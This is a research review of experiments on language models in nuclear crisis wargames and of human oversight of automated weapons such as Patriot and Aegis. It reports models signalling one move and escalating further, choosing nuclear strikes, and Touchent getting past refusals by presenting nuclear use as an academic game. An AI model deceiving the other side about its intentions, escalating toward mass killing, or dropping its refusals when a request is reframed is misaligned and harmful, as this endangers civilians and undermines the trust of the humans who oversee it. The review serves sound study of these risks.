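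Payne looked for deception by comparing the models' signals with their actions. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than it had signalled in 70% of cases. In one game it signalled that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward but instead threatened the enemy's cities. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time; otherwise it did either more or less than it had signalled. Payne argues that GPT-5.2 deceived more subtly, by building a reputation for restraint over 18 turns and then exploiting it with a sudden nuclear attack. That reading is doubtful because GPT-5.2 signalled a campaign of nuclear strikes on that turn and chose exactly that, although its opponent could not see the signal in time.

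### Counting nuclear use

Payne reports the figure of 95% for two different results, so any press report that quotes it needs checking. In 95% of games both sides at least signalled with nuclear weapons, for instance by putting forces on alert, and in 95% at least one side reached the threshold for tactical nuclear use. The exception to the second result was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond signalling.

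Even the second figure may overstate how often a weapon exploded. Payne's ladder places two threats against the enemy's homeland at 850 and 950, above the limited strike at 450. A model that went straight to such a threat would count as having crossed the tactical threshold even if it had fired nothing. Payne notes three cases in which strategic threats carried less than full weight in the game because nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon.

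Percentages of games also look more alarming than percentages of choices. In 28 of the roughly 650 choices, a model went to 450 or above with at least one turn still to play. The final turns could add at most 42 more, two for each game, so between 4% and 11% of all choices reached that level. Both percentages are legitimate. The first measures how often a game reaches that level at all, which matters because one nuclear strike is enough to ruin a game, and the second measures how often models choose it.

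### Deadlines and accidents

GPT-5.2 changed most when time ran short. It crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. If the deadline made no difference and the 14 results were independent, the chance of finding only one of the nine crossings among the six appearances without a deadline would be:

C(9, 1) × C(5, 5) / C(14, 6) = 9 / 3,003 ≈ 0.003

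Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, despite the small number of games. In one game, two sides competed for mineral deposits, and whoever held more territory after turn 15 would take everything. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It described nuclear use as extremely dangerous but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then launched a limited strike and won.

The cause of the change is less certain than the change itself, because Payne did not run the same scenario with and without a deadline. He acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline from those of the scenario. The deadline games included one in which defeat meant the execution or imprisonment of the leadership, and another in which the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack. Stakes like these could make a model more aggressive even without a deadline. The games do show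 that a model can look restrained in one set of tests and behave very differently in another.

GPT-5.2 never chose full nuclear war, but accidents took it there twice. Under Payne's accident rule, any move on a nuclear rung had a 5% to 15% chance of going one to three rungs higher than the player intended, and only that player knew it was an accident. In one game GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning, one rung below full war. In the other it chose a campaign of tactical strikes, three rungs below, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". Accidents turned both into attacks on cities. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose full nuclear war, but he explains in the main text that the accidents caused it. GPT-5.2 did hold back from the top rung, but this gave little protection because an accident could still raise a lower move to full war.

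Only Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war, on the fourth turn of the scenario about an imminent enemy attack. Payne's briefing for that scenario warned that failing to act first meant "certain destruction" and said that success required decisive nuclear action, so Gemini did what its instructions recommended. The briefing does not fully excuse this choice, because in the same scenario Claude began by returning to the starting positions, on the grounds that the intelligence might be wrong, and went on to win.

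### The same question asked five times

Twenty-one games are too few to show how stable such behaviour is. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) reports a much larger test with simpler questions. The researchers work at CSIS, the Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, a company that has also worked with the Pentagon on language models. Their 151 scenarios draw on research into past crises and use real countries as the decision-makers. Eight models answered every version five times, with the options in random order, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the model recommends one of five courses to a nuclear-armed state: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force.

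The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both from Chinese developers. Nearly all of these were threats, with nuclear use below 2% for every model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never choosing it. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose not to escalate more often than any other model, at 58%, but it also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%. Restraint in a crisis did not predict support for arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, yet it declined to cooperate with arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven.

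All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this on 42%. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an officer who asks once has a 20% chance of seeing that advice, and one who asks three times has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of seeing it at least once. Asking a model again, as one might sensibly do to check a colleague's view, therefore also changes which options reach the commander. Consistency doesn't guarantee caution, as Gemini, the most consistent of the eight models, shows.

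The country in the prompt had a larger effect than alarming language. Averaged over all models, the nuclear-option rate was 31% when the model advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in nuclear doctrine. In a sample of answers about China, for example, a quarter mentioned its no-first-use policy. Jensen and colleagues therefore avoid calling the differences bias. They also added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. This raised the rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, but did not change it significantly for the other five models. When the added text mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's rate rose significantly, by 5.4 points. GPT-5.2's small shift in these tests makes it less likely that alarming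 language alone explains its large change in behaviour in Payne's games.

### Why the figures for one model differ so much

GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, and crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 64% of Payne's games. In Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), it launched nuclear weapons in every English-language run.

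Repetition explains part of the gap, because a low rate on a single question can become a serious risk over a long crisis. If a model chooses nuclear use with probability p on each turn, and the turns are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in n turns is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average. At 1.9% per turn, the highest rate that Jensen and colleagues found for any model, 26% of 16-turn games would include a nuclear strike, which is still well below 64% or 100%.

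The rules of the games probably account for much of the rest. Payne's models gained ground by escalating further than the opponent, and they could see the results after each turn. A concession lost ground and gained nothing in return, because the game had no trade, no grateful ally and no voters who wanted peace. The models also refused symbolic gestures, so their refusal to concede is still notable, but it is weaker evidence about diplomacy than it first appears.

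Touchent removed every strategic reason for restraint. His nine models advised a country that had already armed its nuclear weapons, against an opponent that had none. He told them that their leadership expected them to win and that there would be no retaliation, and he left out any mention of civilians or ethics. Launching guaranteed victory, but in the mildest of his three scenarios the country was certain to win without it. Even in that scenario, six of the nine models launched in more than half of their runs with English prompts. He presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about nuclear use. The experiment therefore shows that a change of presentation can get round a refusal. It gives little evidence of what the same models would advise if the briefing mentioned the people in the target cities.

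His main finding concerns language. In that mildest scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. When neither side was ahead, the rate fell from 93% to 17%. Touchent then separated the language of the prompt from the language in which he told the model to reason, again in the mildest scenario:

| Language of the prompt | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
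|---|---|---|
| English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language of the reasoning had the larger effect. With an English prompt and no instruction about language, the model launched in 40% of runs (top left figure). Adding a sentence that told it to do its analysis in English more than doubled that rate, though no officer would regard the sentence as strategic guidance.

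### Attempts to reduce escalation

If wording can make a model more aggressive, it should also be able to make it less so. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested this in a simplified version of the wargame by Rivera and colleagues, using a small freely available model, Mistral-7B. They changed the instructions and also the temperature, the setting that controls randomness. A language model gives every possible next word k a raw score z and turns the scores into probabilities, much as a classifier does, but first divides them by the temperature T:

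pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

If two words have raw scores of 2 and 0, the first has a probability of 88% at a temperature of 1 and 98% at a temperature of 0.5. At temperatures close to zero, the model almost always picks the most likely word.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
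| Short summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of a hostile response | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction to consider de-escalation also reduced nuclear strikes to zero. Giving the models knowledge of the research helped much less than telling them what to consider before acting. Escalation still rose over the 14 days under every treatment, but on the last day it was about 40% lower with the lowest temperature setting or the de-escalation instruction than with neither.

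Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, since officials already use them and can control them with simple methods. The effects are large enough to take seriously, but they come from one model and ten runs per treatment. Elbaum and Panter chose Mistral because they expected it to escalate more than the models in the original study, which would have made it a hard test. But its starting score was 6.37, lower than the averages of 20.87 for GPT-3.5 and 9.78 for GPT-4 in the original neutral scenario.

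Lowering the temperature also suppresses unlikely answers, whatever they are. This helps when a model usually recommends talks and occasionally recommends a strike, but it would not help with GPT-5.2 in Touchent's experiment, which usually chose to launch. Whoever writes the prompt can leave out the instructions or reverse them. A lower score also does not necessarily mean better advice. A model that surrendered at once would have done very well in Elbaum and Panter's study, because, as they acknowledge, they did not measure whether the countries achieved their other goals.

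### Imitation or a different logic

Much of what the models wrote in these games is recognisably human. Payne found them reasoning about credibility, reputation and closing windows of opportunity in terms familiar from Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, the leading American theorists of nuclear bargaining and escalation. His prompts encouraged this a little by mentioning escalation control and describing two Cold War leaders, but they did not explain the theories. Rivera and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that models may escalate because scholars of international relations have written far more about how crises get worse than about how they calm down. Payne adds that Cold War strategists often treated tactical nuclear weapons as usable, so a model that does the same may be repeating them.

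Touchent's results partly fit this explanation. When Claude reasoned in Japanese, it often wrote about moral cost and millions of lives, though the prompt mentioned neither. He suggests that the memory of the atomic bombings persists in the vocabulary of Japanese texts, which includes a family of words for people and objects that survived them. In English, Claude launched in 1 of the 13 runs where its reasoning used moral terms and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. But no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki, and nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data. In the mildest scenario, Claude Sonnet's launch rate also fell to zero in French, which the history of the bombings does not explain.

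Payne offers two explanations for the models' readiness to use nuclear weapons. They may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Or people may be less restrained than they believe, and the models would then be imitating them well. Great powers have had few nuclear crises, so the taboo against nuclear use may never have been under enough pressure to break. Jensen and colleagues' results suggest that models have at least some taboo, because with ordinary scenarios and no prize for winning, every model avoided nuclear use in at least 98% of answers.

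The way a model arrives at an argument is more non-human than the argument itself. It can argue fluently for a hawkish or a dovish response, and which one it argues for may depend on a synonym, the language of the analysis or a random draw. This is the clearest example of the association claim about non-human logic. People are also swayed by how a question is worded, but no one has tested how much national security experts' advice would vary under the same rewordings and repetitions. It is fair to call the models unstable, but we don't yet know how much less stable they are than a human staff.

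### From the game to the command post

The main limitation of the nuclear studies is that Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues did not test people on the same tasks, so none of them can show that a model is more willing than a human leader to use nuclear weapons. The fixed menus of answers also distort the results. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. All 14 of those arms-control answers proposed conditional cooperation, which the original menu of "cooperate" or "do not cooperate" did not allow. A real adviser can also propose sending a private message, calling an ally or waiting for better intelligence.

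These simplifications could make models look worse or better than they would be in practice. Real crises also involve forged reports and adversaries who would try to influence what the model reads, and none of these experiments tested how models handle either.

In the simulations by Payne and by Rivera and colleagues, the models' choices took effect directly, whereas an adviser's recommendation needs someone to accept it. Rivera and colleagues considered advice a more likely and safer use of models, but warned that leaders might come to carry out a model's proposals with little thought, which would effectively leave the model in charge. A leader can reject a bad recommendation, but has more trouble noticing an option that the model never listed. Advice therefore carries a smaller risk than delegation, but the simulations cannot measure that risk because they include no human decision-maker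 for the model to influence.

Shrivastava and colleagues list US Marine Corps and Army projects that use language models in battle planning, and reports of similar interest in Britain, Australia and China. Rivera and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that in 2023 the Pentagon tested five models on planning for a simulated conflict. US forces have since reportedly used Claude through Maven in a real war. None of the studies identifies a state that has put a language model into its nuclear early warning, planning or launch systems, but such systems are secret, so the lack of a public example proves little. Payne writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of those decisions, but a model that summarised intelligence or drafted options for a president would not break that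 promise.

Any model in such a role would have its own instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues argue that it might behave differently from the versions they tested and would need a separate evaluation, which the public would probably never see.

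## When human approval is a real check

A weapon with a person in the loop fires only if that person approves, while a weapon with a person on the loop fires unless that person stops it. A person out of the loop can no longer affect the attack.

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each engagement (in the loop), and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator intervenes (on the loop) (Hawley, 2017). In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley, an army psychologist who worked on Patriot over more than 35 years, stresses that these are very different jobs. An operator who authorises each shot has to keep following the battle, while one who only supervises may have nothing to do for hours and then have a minute to work out what is going on.

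A person in the loop has to act, but can do so without judgement. An officer can, for example, approve every proposal on a screen without reading it. To judge a proposal, he needs enough time to examine it, information that did not come from the machine, an understanding of how the machine goes wrong, and the freedom to refuse.

### Telling right proposals from wrong ones

A simple calculation shows what a review adds. Let e be the share of the software's proposals that are wrong, c the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer refuses, and r the share of right proposals that he refuses. Among the proposals he approves, the share that is wrong is:

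e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

Suppose the software proposes 100 targets and ten are wrong. A careful reviewer refuses seven of the ten wrong targets and nine of the 90 right ones. He approves 84 targets, of which three, or 3.6%, are wrong. Another reviewer refuses 30 targets at random. On average, he approves 63 right targets and seven wrong ones, so 10% of the targets he approves are still wrong. Frequent refusals therefore don't prove that a review works. The reviewer has to refuse a larger share of the wrong targets than of the right ones, and he can do that only if he has information that distinguishes them.

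Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or one's own doubts, lowers c. It can lead a person to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The staff who expected Maven to warn them about outdated intelligence before the Minab strike may have made the second mistake. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing and raises r, because people reject a machine's advice even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than they are.

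### Petrov and the false missile warning

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. According to *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (Kania, 2018), Petrov doubted the report because it showed only a few missiles, and he understood that a real American attack would involve a massive salvo.

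Petrov's reasoning can be written as a calculation of odds:

odds of an attack after the report = odds before × P(few missiles if attack) / P(few missiles if fault)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Petrov at first thought an attack and a fault equally likely. Suppose also that a real attack would look this small one time in 50, and a fault four times in five. The odds of an attack then fall to 0.02 / 0.8, or 1 to 40, a probability of about 2%. Petrov did not work this out on paper, and Kania describes his decision as partly a guess and gut instinct. But the example shows why his knowledge of what a real attack would look like was so useful. It came from outside the warning system, so the fault in the system could not affect it.

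Petrov's case is good evidence that a person can catch a machine's error when he has independent knowledge and is willing to use it, but poor evidence that people usually do. Kania thinks another officer might well have trusted the system and reported an attack. Petrov is famous because he was right, and one success can't show how often officers fail to recognize false alarms or would dismiss real ones. His reasoning would also have misled him if the United States had begun with a small attack.

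### How the Vincennes shot down an airliner

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai. The plane left from Bandar Abbas, an airfield Iran used for both military and civilian flights. About seven minutes later the ship's captain decided to fire two missiles, which killed all 290 people on the plane.

Writers have drawn opposite lessons from this accident. Kania writes that the ship's Aegis combat system wrongly identified the airliner as a fighter and that the crew trusted it too much. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected that identification. The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*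 (1988), supports neither version. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that the sensor data was accurate. He added that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify an aircraft's type, which remained a matter for human judgement.

The first mistake was to misidentify the aircraft. A crew member checking transponder signals picked up a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters. He had aimed his equipment at the area around Bandar Abbas, and it did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main radar system never recorded the code, but he announced an F-14. Only one officer questioned the label, suggesting that the aircraft might be a commercial flight.

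A sailor then reported several times that the aircraft was descending and speeding up towards the ship, although his own screen must have shown it climbing steadily. By the end he was shouting. The officer in charge of air defence could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he passed the report to the captain without looking. He later said he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable. The captain was watching a large display that could not show altitude in real time, and was occupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun.

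General George Crist, the head of Central Command, cited a medical team's explanation, "scenario fulfillment". The sailor was certain that an F-14 was attacking, and under stress his mind may have rejected data that did not fit. On this account, human error was the main cause of the accident, and awkward equipment contributed. The accident is an example of neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion, because no machine had concluded that the aircraft was a fighter and Aegis had offered no identification for the crew to reject.

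Crist and Crowe disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered repeated warnings and was low enough to attack. Both men belonged to the armed forces that fired the missiles, and the inquiry lacked Iranian evidence such as the flight recorder. But the inquiry's finding about the altitude is credible, because it came from the ship's own data tapes and contradicted the ship's report.

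The accident is a warning against treating human judgement as a safe alternative to the machine. An automatic "ascending" label might have helped, and Crowe recommended that the Navy consider one. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon planned to change the displays and introduce psychological testing of operators.

### Patriot's two friendly aircraft

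During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the loss of one of them, a British Tornado, on 22 March. As the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait, a battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification criteria covered such missiles from all over the world and were so broad that the Tornado's flight path met them.

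The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had a fault unknown to its crew. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second identification signal used by coalition aircraft. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew could not see the wider air picture. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. US investigators found no negligence because the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

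The crew could therefore refuse, but they had almost no information beyond what Patriot gave them. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Commanders responded by adding a human check. As Hawley recounts, they put the launchers on standby so Patriot could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone had taken a second look. Later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a shot. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Once a launcher was ready, Patriot fired at the nonexistent missile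 without the second look, and its interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18.

These accidents are much better examples of over-trust than the Vincennes, but they don't show that the crews were unusually gullible. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the problem back to years before the war. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the army did not include this in its training or procedures. Instead, it taught crews fixed drills and placed inexperienced people in important positions. In a briefing reported in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), the army said that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of the wider air situation had atrophied. As Kahn and colleagues point out, when an organisation's procedures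 have people trust a machine more than is warranted, the cause is the organisation's decision and not only the operator's bias.

The accidents also do not show that Patriot should have had no automatic mode. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Hawley says such engagements are too complex and fast for people to control each step.

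The errors were more serious because real targets were rare. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition sorties. But it carried out only 11 engagements during the war, so 18% of them hit a friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board concluded that largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

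### Experiments with aircraft and advice

Accidents can show how over-trust happens, but measuring how common it is requires experiments. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each.

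In most rounds they then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The researchers described its source as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested and trained. They decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received a suggestion. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on their knowledge of AI and experience with it. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background changed their answer 20% of the time, those with somewhat more 25%, and those with the most 16%. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding.

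The pattern is plausible, but a changed answer is not necessarily a sign of bias, because the advice may have been right. The average participant identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and it is reasonable for someone who is guessing to accept advice. There were also few experts at the upper end of the scale. Only 25 of more than 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

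In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the civilians 18%. The paper also gives figures of 3.9% and 9.0%, which appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

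Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of these rounds and civilians in 45%, and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. This result is doubtful. The analysis was meant to cover only rounds in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so about 524 rounds should have included AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the first answer. The analysis includes 516, nearly all of them. It therefore seems to count cadets who kept a correct first answer as having rejected correct advice.

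The comparison between cadets and civilians is more convincing, although it can't establish that military education made the difference. The cadets got 77% of the practice aircraft right and the civilians 52%. The civilians had also taken the test in 2022, when people had less experience of AI tools. The cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but neither of these predicted who would follow it. The study does not identify what protected the cadets.

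The cadets also recorded their own answers before they saw any advice. An officer who reviews a proposed target usually sees the proposal before he has formed his own judgement, which may make him more likely than the cadets to accept a mistake. The cadets also weren't in battle, and no commander was waiting for their answers. Paul Lushenko's studies of military attitudes, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that some respondents trusted AI in theory but were conservative about its use and oversight. Such views are encouraging, but we can't tell from them what the same people would do if they had a minute to decide.

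### Remedies for over-trust

Training is the most obvious remedy, and the cadets' results give it some support, but Patriot's record is less encouraging. After 2003 the army added situations like the two accidents to its training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that the training had not become much longer, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, found the training inadequate for complex engagements in tests of three successive versions of Patriot's software, the last reported in April 2013. Rehearsing old accidents may teach crews to recognise those accidents without preparing them for a new one. Hawley wants longer training with hard cases, and crews who stay in the job long enough to learn when to trust the system.

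Better software helps too, but it can weaken the human check. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose an aid makes ten mistakes in 100 proposals and its users miss three of them. A better aid makes only two mistakes, but its users have stopped checking and miss both. Fewer errors get through, so the better aid is still worth having, but the lack of checking would matter a great deal if conditions changed and the aid began to fail more often.

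Another proposal is to display how uncertain the machine is. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the description made almost no difference in the younger civilian sample. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. It would be in ordinary life, but the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right. The result therefore also shows that a false assurance can influence careful people. A displayed confidence score would have the same effect if it came from software like the Air Force program that was usually wrong but highly confident.

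Explanations of the machine's output can also increase misplaced trust. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, this can happen when explanations are simplistic or when they are mentally demanding. The most effective designs encourage users to verify the output independently.

Forced delay is useful if better information is likely to arrive in the meantime. It would probably have saved the Tornado, because the aircraft's changing flight path would have corrected the classification. The captain of the Vincennes, however, considered firing at 20 miles but held back because his crew had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft. In the extra time, he received false reports that it was descending. Delay is also dangerous when the threat is real, since a crew that waits for an anti-radiation missile to change course may not survive.

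A second reviewer helps only to the extent that he makes different mistakes from the first. If each reviewer misses a share q of the wrong proposals, and ρ measures how closely their misses coincide, the share that both miss is:

q² + ρq(1 − q)

Suppose that two reviewers each miss 30% of wrong proposals. If their mistakes are independent (ρ = 0), both miss only 9%. If their mistakes partly coincide (ρ = 0.5), both miss 19.5%, and if they always miss the same ones (ρ = 1), both miss 30% and the second reviewer adds nothing. On the Vincennes, three other crew members supported the report that the aircraft was descending, but the inquiry could not establish that they had done so independently. A second reviewer should therefore start from different evidence, without hearing the first one's answer. Even then, a second review can block more of the right proposals. If either reviewer can veto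 a proposal and each independently refuses 10% of the right ones, together they refuse 19%.

### Signatures and nominal oversight

A person's approval may show who is answerable for an attack without showing that anyone examined the target. Officials often answer concerns about military AI by promising that a person will make the final decision, but the F/A-18 accident shows why this is not enough. An officer gave the order that led to the launch, but he was not deciding whether the track was a real missile, and he did not know that his order would fire anything. In Hawley's experience, decision-makers say they have met the Pentagon's requirement for "positive human control" even when it amounts to little more than having someone at the controls.

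Human oversight of such systems can be more than nominal. Petrov overruled his warning system, and the cadets followed wrong advice in fewer than one in ten of the rounds where they could check it. Critics sometimes claim that oversight is always nominal, and they can point to the 20-second reviews that Israeli officers described in Gaza, although Kahn and colleagues consider that account probably incorrect.

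Patriot's later history in the same war also counts against it. After the F/A-18 accident, the Air Force allowed Patriot batteries to fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. This was real control, and Patriot launched nothing more during the war. But authorisation would often have come too late for a battery to stop a ballistic missile, and Hawley considers it lucky that no more missiles came. He supports highly automatic operation against a large missile attack, when operators who insisted on approving each shot could be overwhelmed. In such a case, people exercise most of their judgement beforehand, when they decide where and when to switch on the automatic mode.

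For slower decisions, such as which buildings to bomb, an army could test its reviewers by mixing known false targets into the proposals during exercises. Counting how many false and how many genuine targets they refused would give it c and r in the earlier calculation. The results would probably overstate how well the reviewers would do in war, since people who expect a test pay more attention than tired staff in the third month of a war.

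## The arguments for human judgement in lethal decisions

A second machine could also catch some of the first one's mistakes, so being able to catch mistakes does not by itself explain why a person should decide whom to kill. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, gave other reasons in November 2026. He argued that machines cannot understand the value of a life, assess context as people can or make the complex judgements that the law requires. "Nor can objects be held accountable when things go wrong," he added, according to Common Dreams' *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*.

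Türk's statement combines several arguments that need different evidence. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) repeats a useful distinction from the ICRC between objections to what machines can't yet do, which better software could remove, and objections that would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake.

### The law of war and context

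The law of war requires attackers to aim only at military targets (distinction) and to refrain from attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians (proportionality). They must also check the target, choose methods that spare civilians, and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful (precautions). The legal argument for human judgement runs as follows:

1. An attack is lawful only if it meets all these duties.
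2. Whether it meets them depends on context, such as what people near the target intend and how much the target matters at that moment.
3. Machines cannot evaluate this context.
4. A machine that decides for itself whom to attack therefore cannot be relied on to obey the law.

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who co-founded a campaign group against such weapons, defends the second premise in detail in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012). He objects to treating distinction as a rule for sorting people into two categories. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and the ICRC's guidance sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to do enough harm, cause that harm in one causal step, and be meant to help one side against the other. A civilian who drives shells to a gun in action may meet all three conditions.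 If he drives the same shells from a factory to a depot, he probably doesn't, although the lorry looks the same from a drone overhead.

Surrender is a good test of the argument because the rule is short. Soldiers may not attack an enemy who clearly shows that he wants to surrender, as long as he stops fighting and does not try to escape. Developers could train a classifier on pictures of raised hands and white cloth, and have the weapon hold its fire if it detects either. But a wounded man may be able to lift only one arm, and another may wave a shirt to lure his enemies into the open. A sergeant would try to work out what each man is doing and why, whereas the classifier compares shapes. Still, a better model might recognise surrender more often than a frightened sergeant does. The third premise concerns only existing machines, so progress could make it false.

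The best objection is that weapons have never had to evaluate context. An artillery shell can't recognise a white flag, but its use is lawful if the officer who fires it has made the necessary judgements beforehand. By the same reasoning, an officer could judge an area before releasing an autonomous weapon into it.

This answer works only while the officer's judgement remains correct. Suppose, for illustration, that in any hour there is a 10% chance of a change at the target that makes the attack unlawful, such as a surrender or the arrival of a family. The chance of such a change within t hours is then 1 − 0.9ᵗ, which is about 0.2% for a shell that lands one minute after the order and 27% for a munition that searches for three hours. The legal argument is therefore a good reason to limit how long and where a weapon may search, especially in a town, but a much weaker reason to object to a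 weapon that strikes within seconds or searches an empty stretch of sea.

Proportionality is harder for machines because the law gives no number to calculate. Suppose an enemy headquarters occupies part of a block of flats. Software estimates an 80% chance that the flats are empty, a 15% chance that five civilians are inside and a 5% chance that there are 40. If a strike would kill everyone inside, the expected number of civilian deaths is 0.80 × 0 + 0.15 × 5 + 0.05 × 40 = 2.75. A second headquarters is known to have three civilian cleaners inside. A program that minimised expected civilian deaths would strike the flats. An officer might refuse to take a one in 20 chance of killing 40 people, particularly if an hour's observation could show whether anyone was home.

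The officer would also have to decide whether the deaths were excessive compared with the military advantage. That advantage is large if the headquarters is directing an attack tonight, and small if its staff are packing to leave. Asaro argues that neither side of this comparison has a fixed value, and that people partly set the values by making the judgement. He quotes Brian Burridge, who commanded British forces in Iraq in 2003, as saying that a human at the end of the chain is legally expected to make the last assessment.

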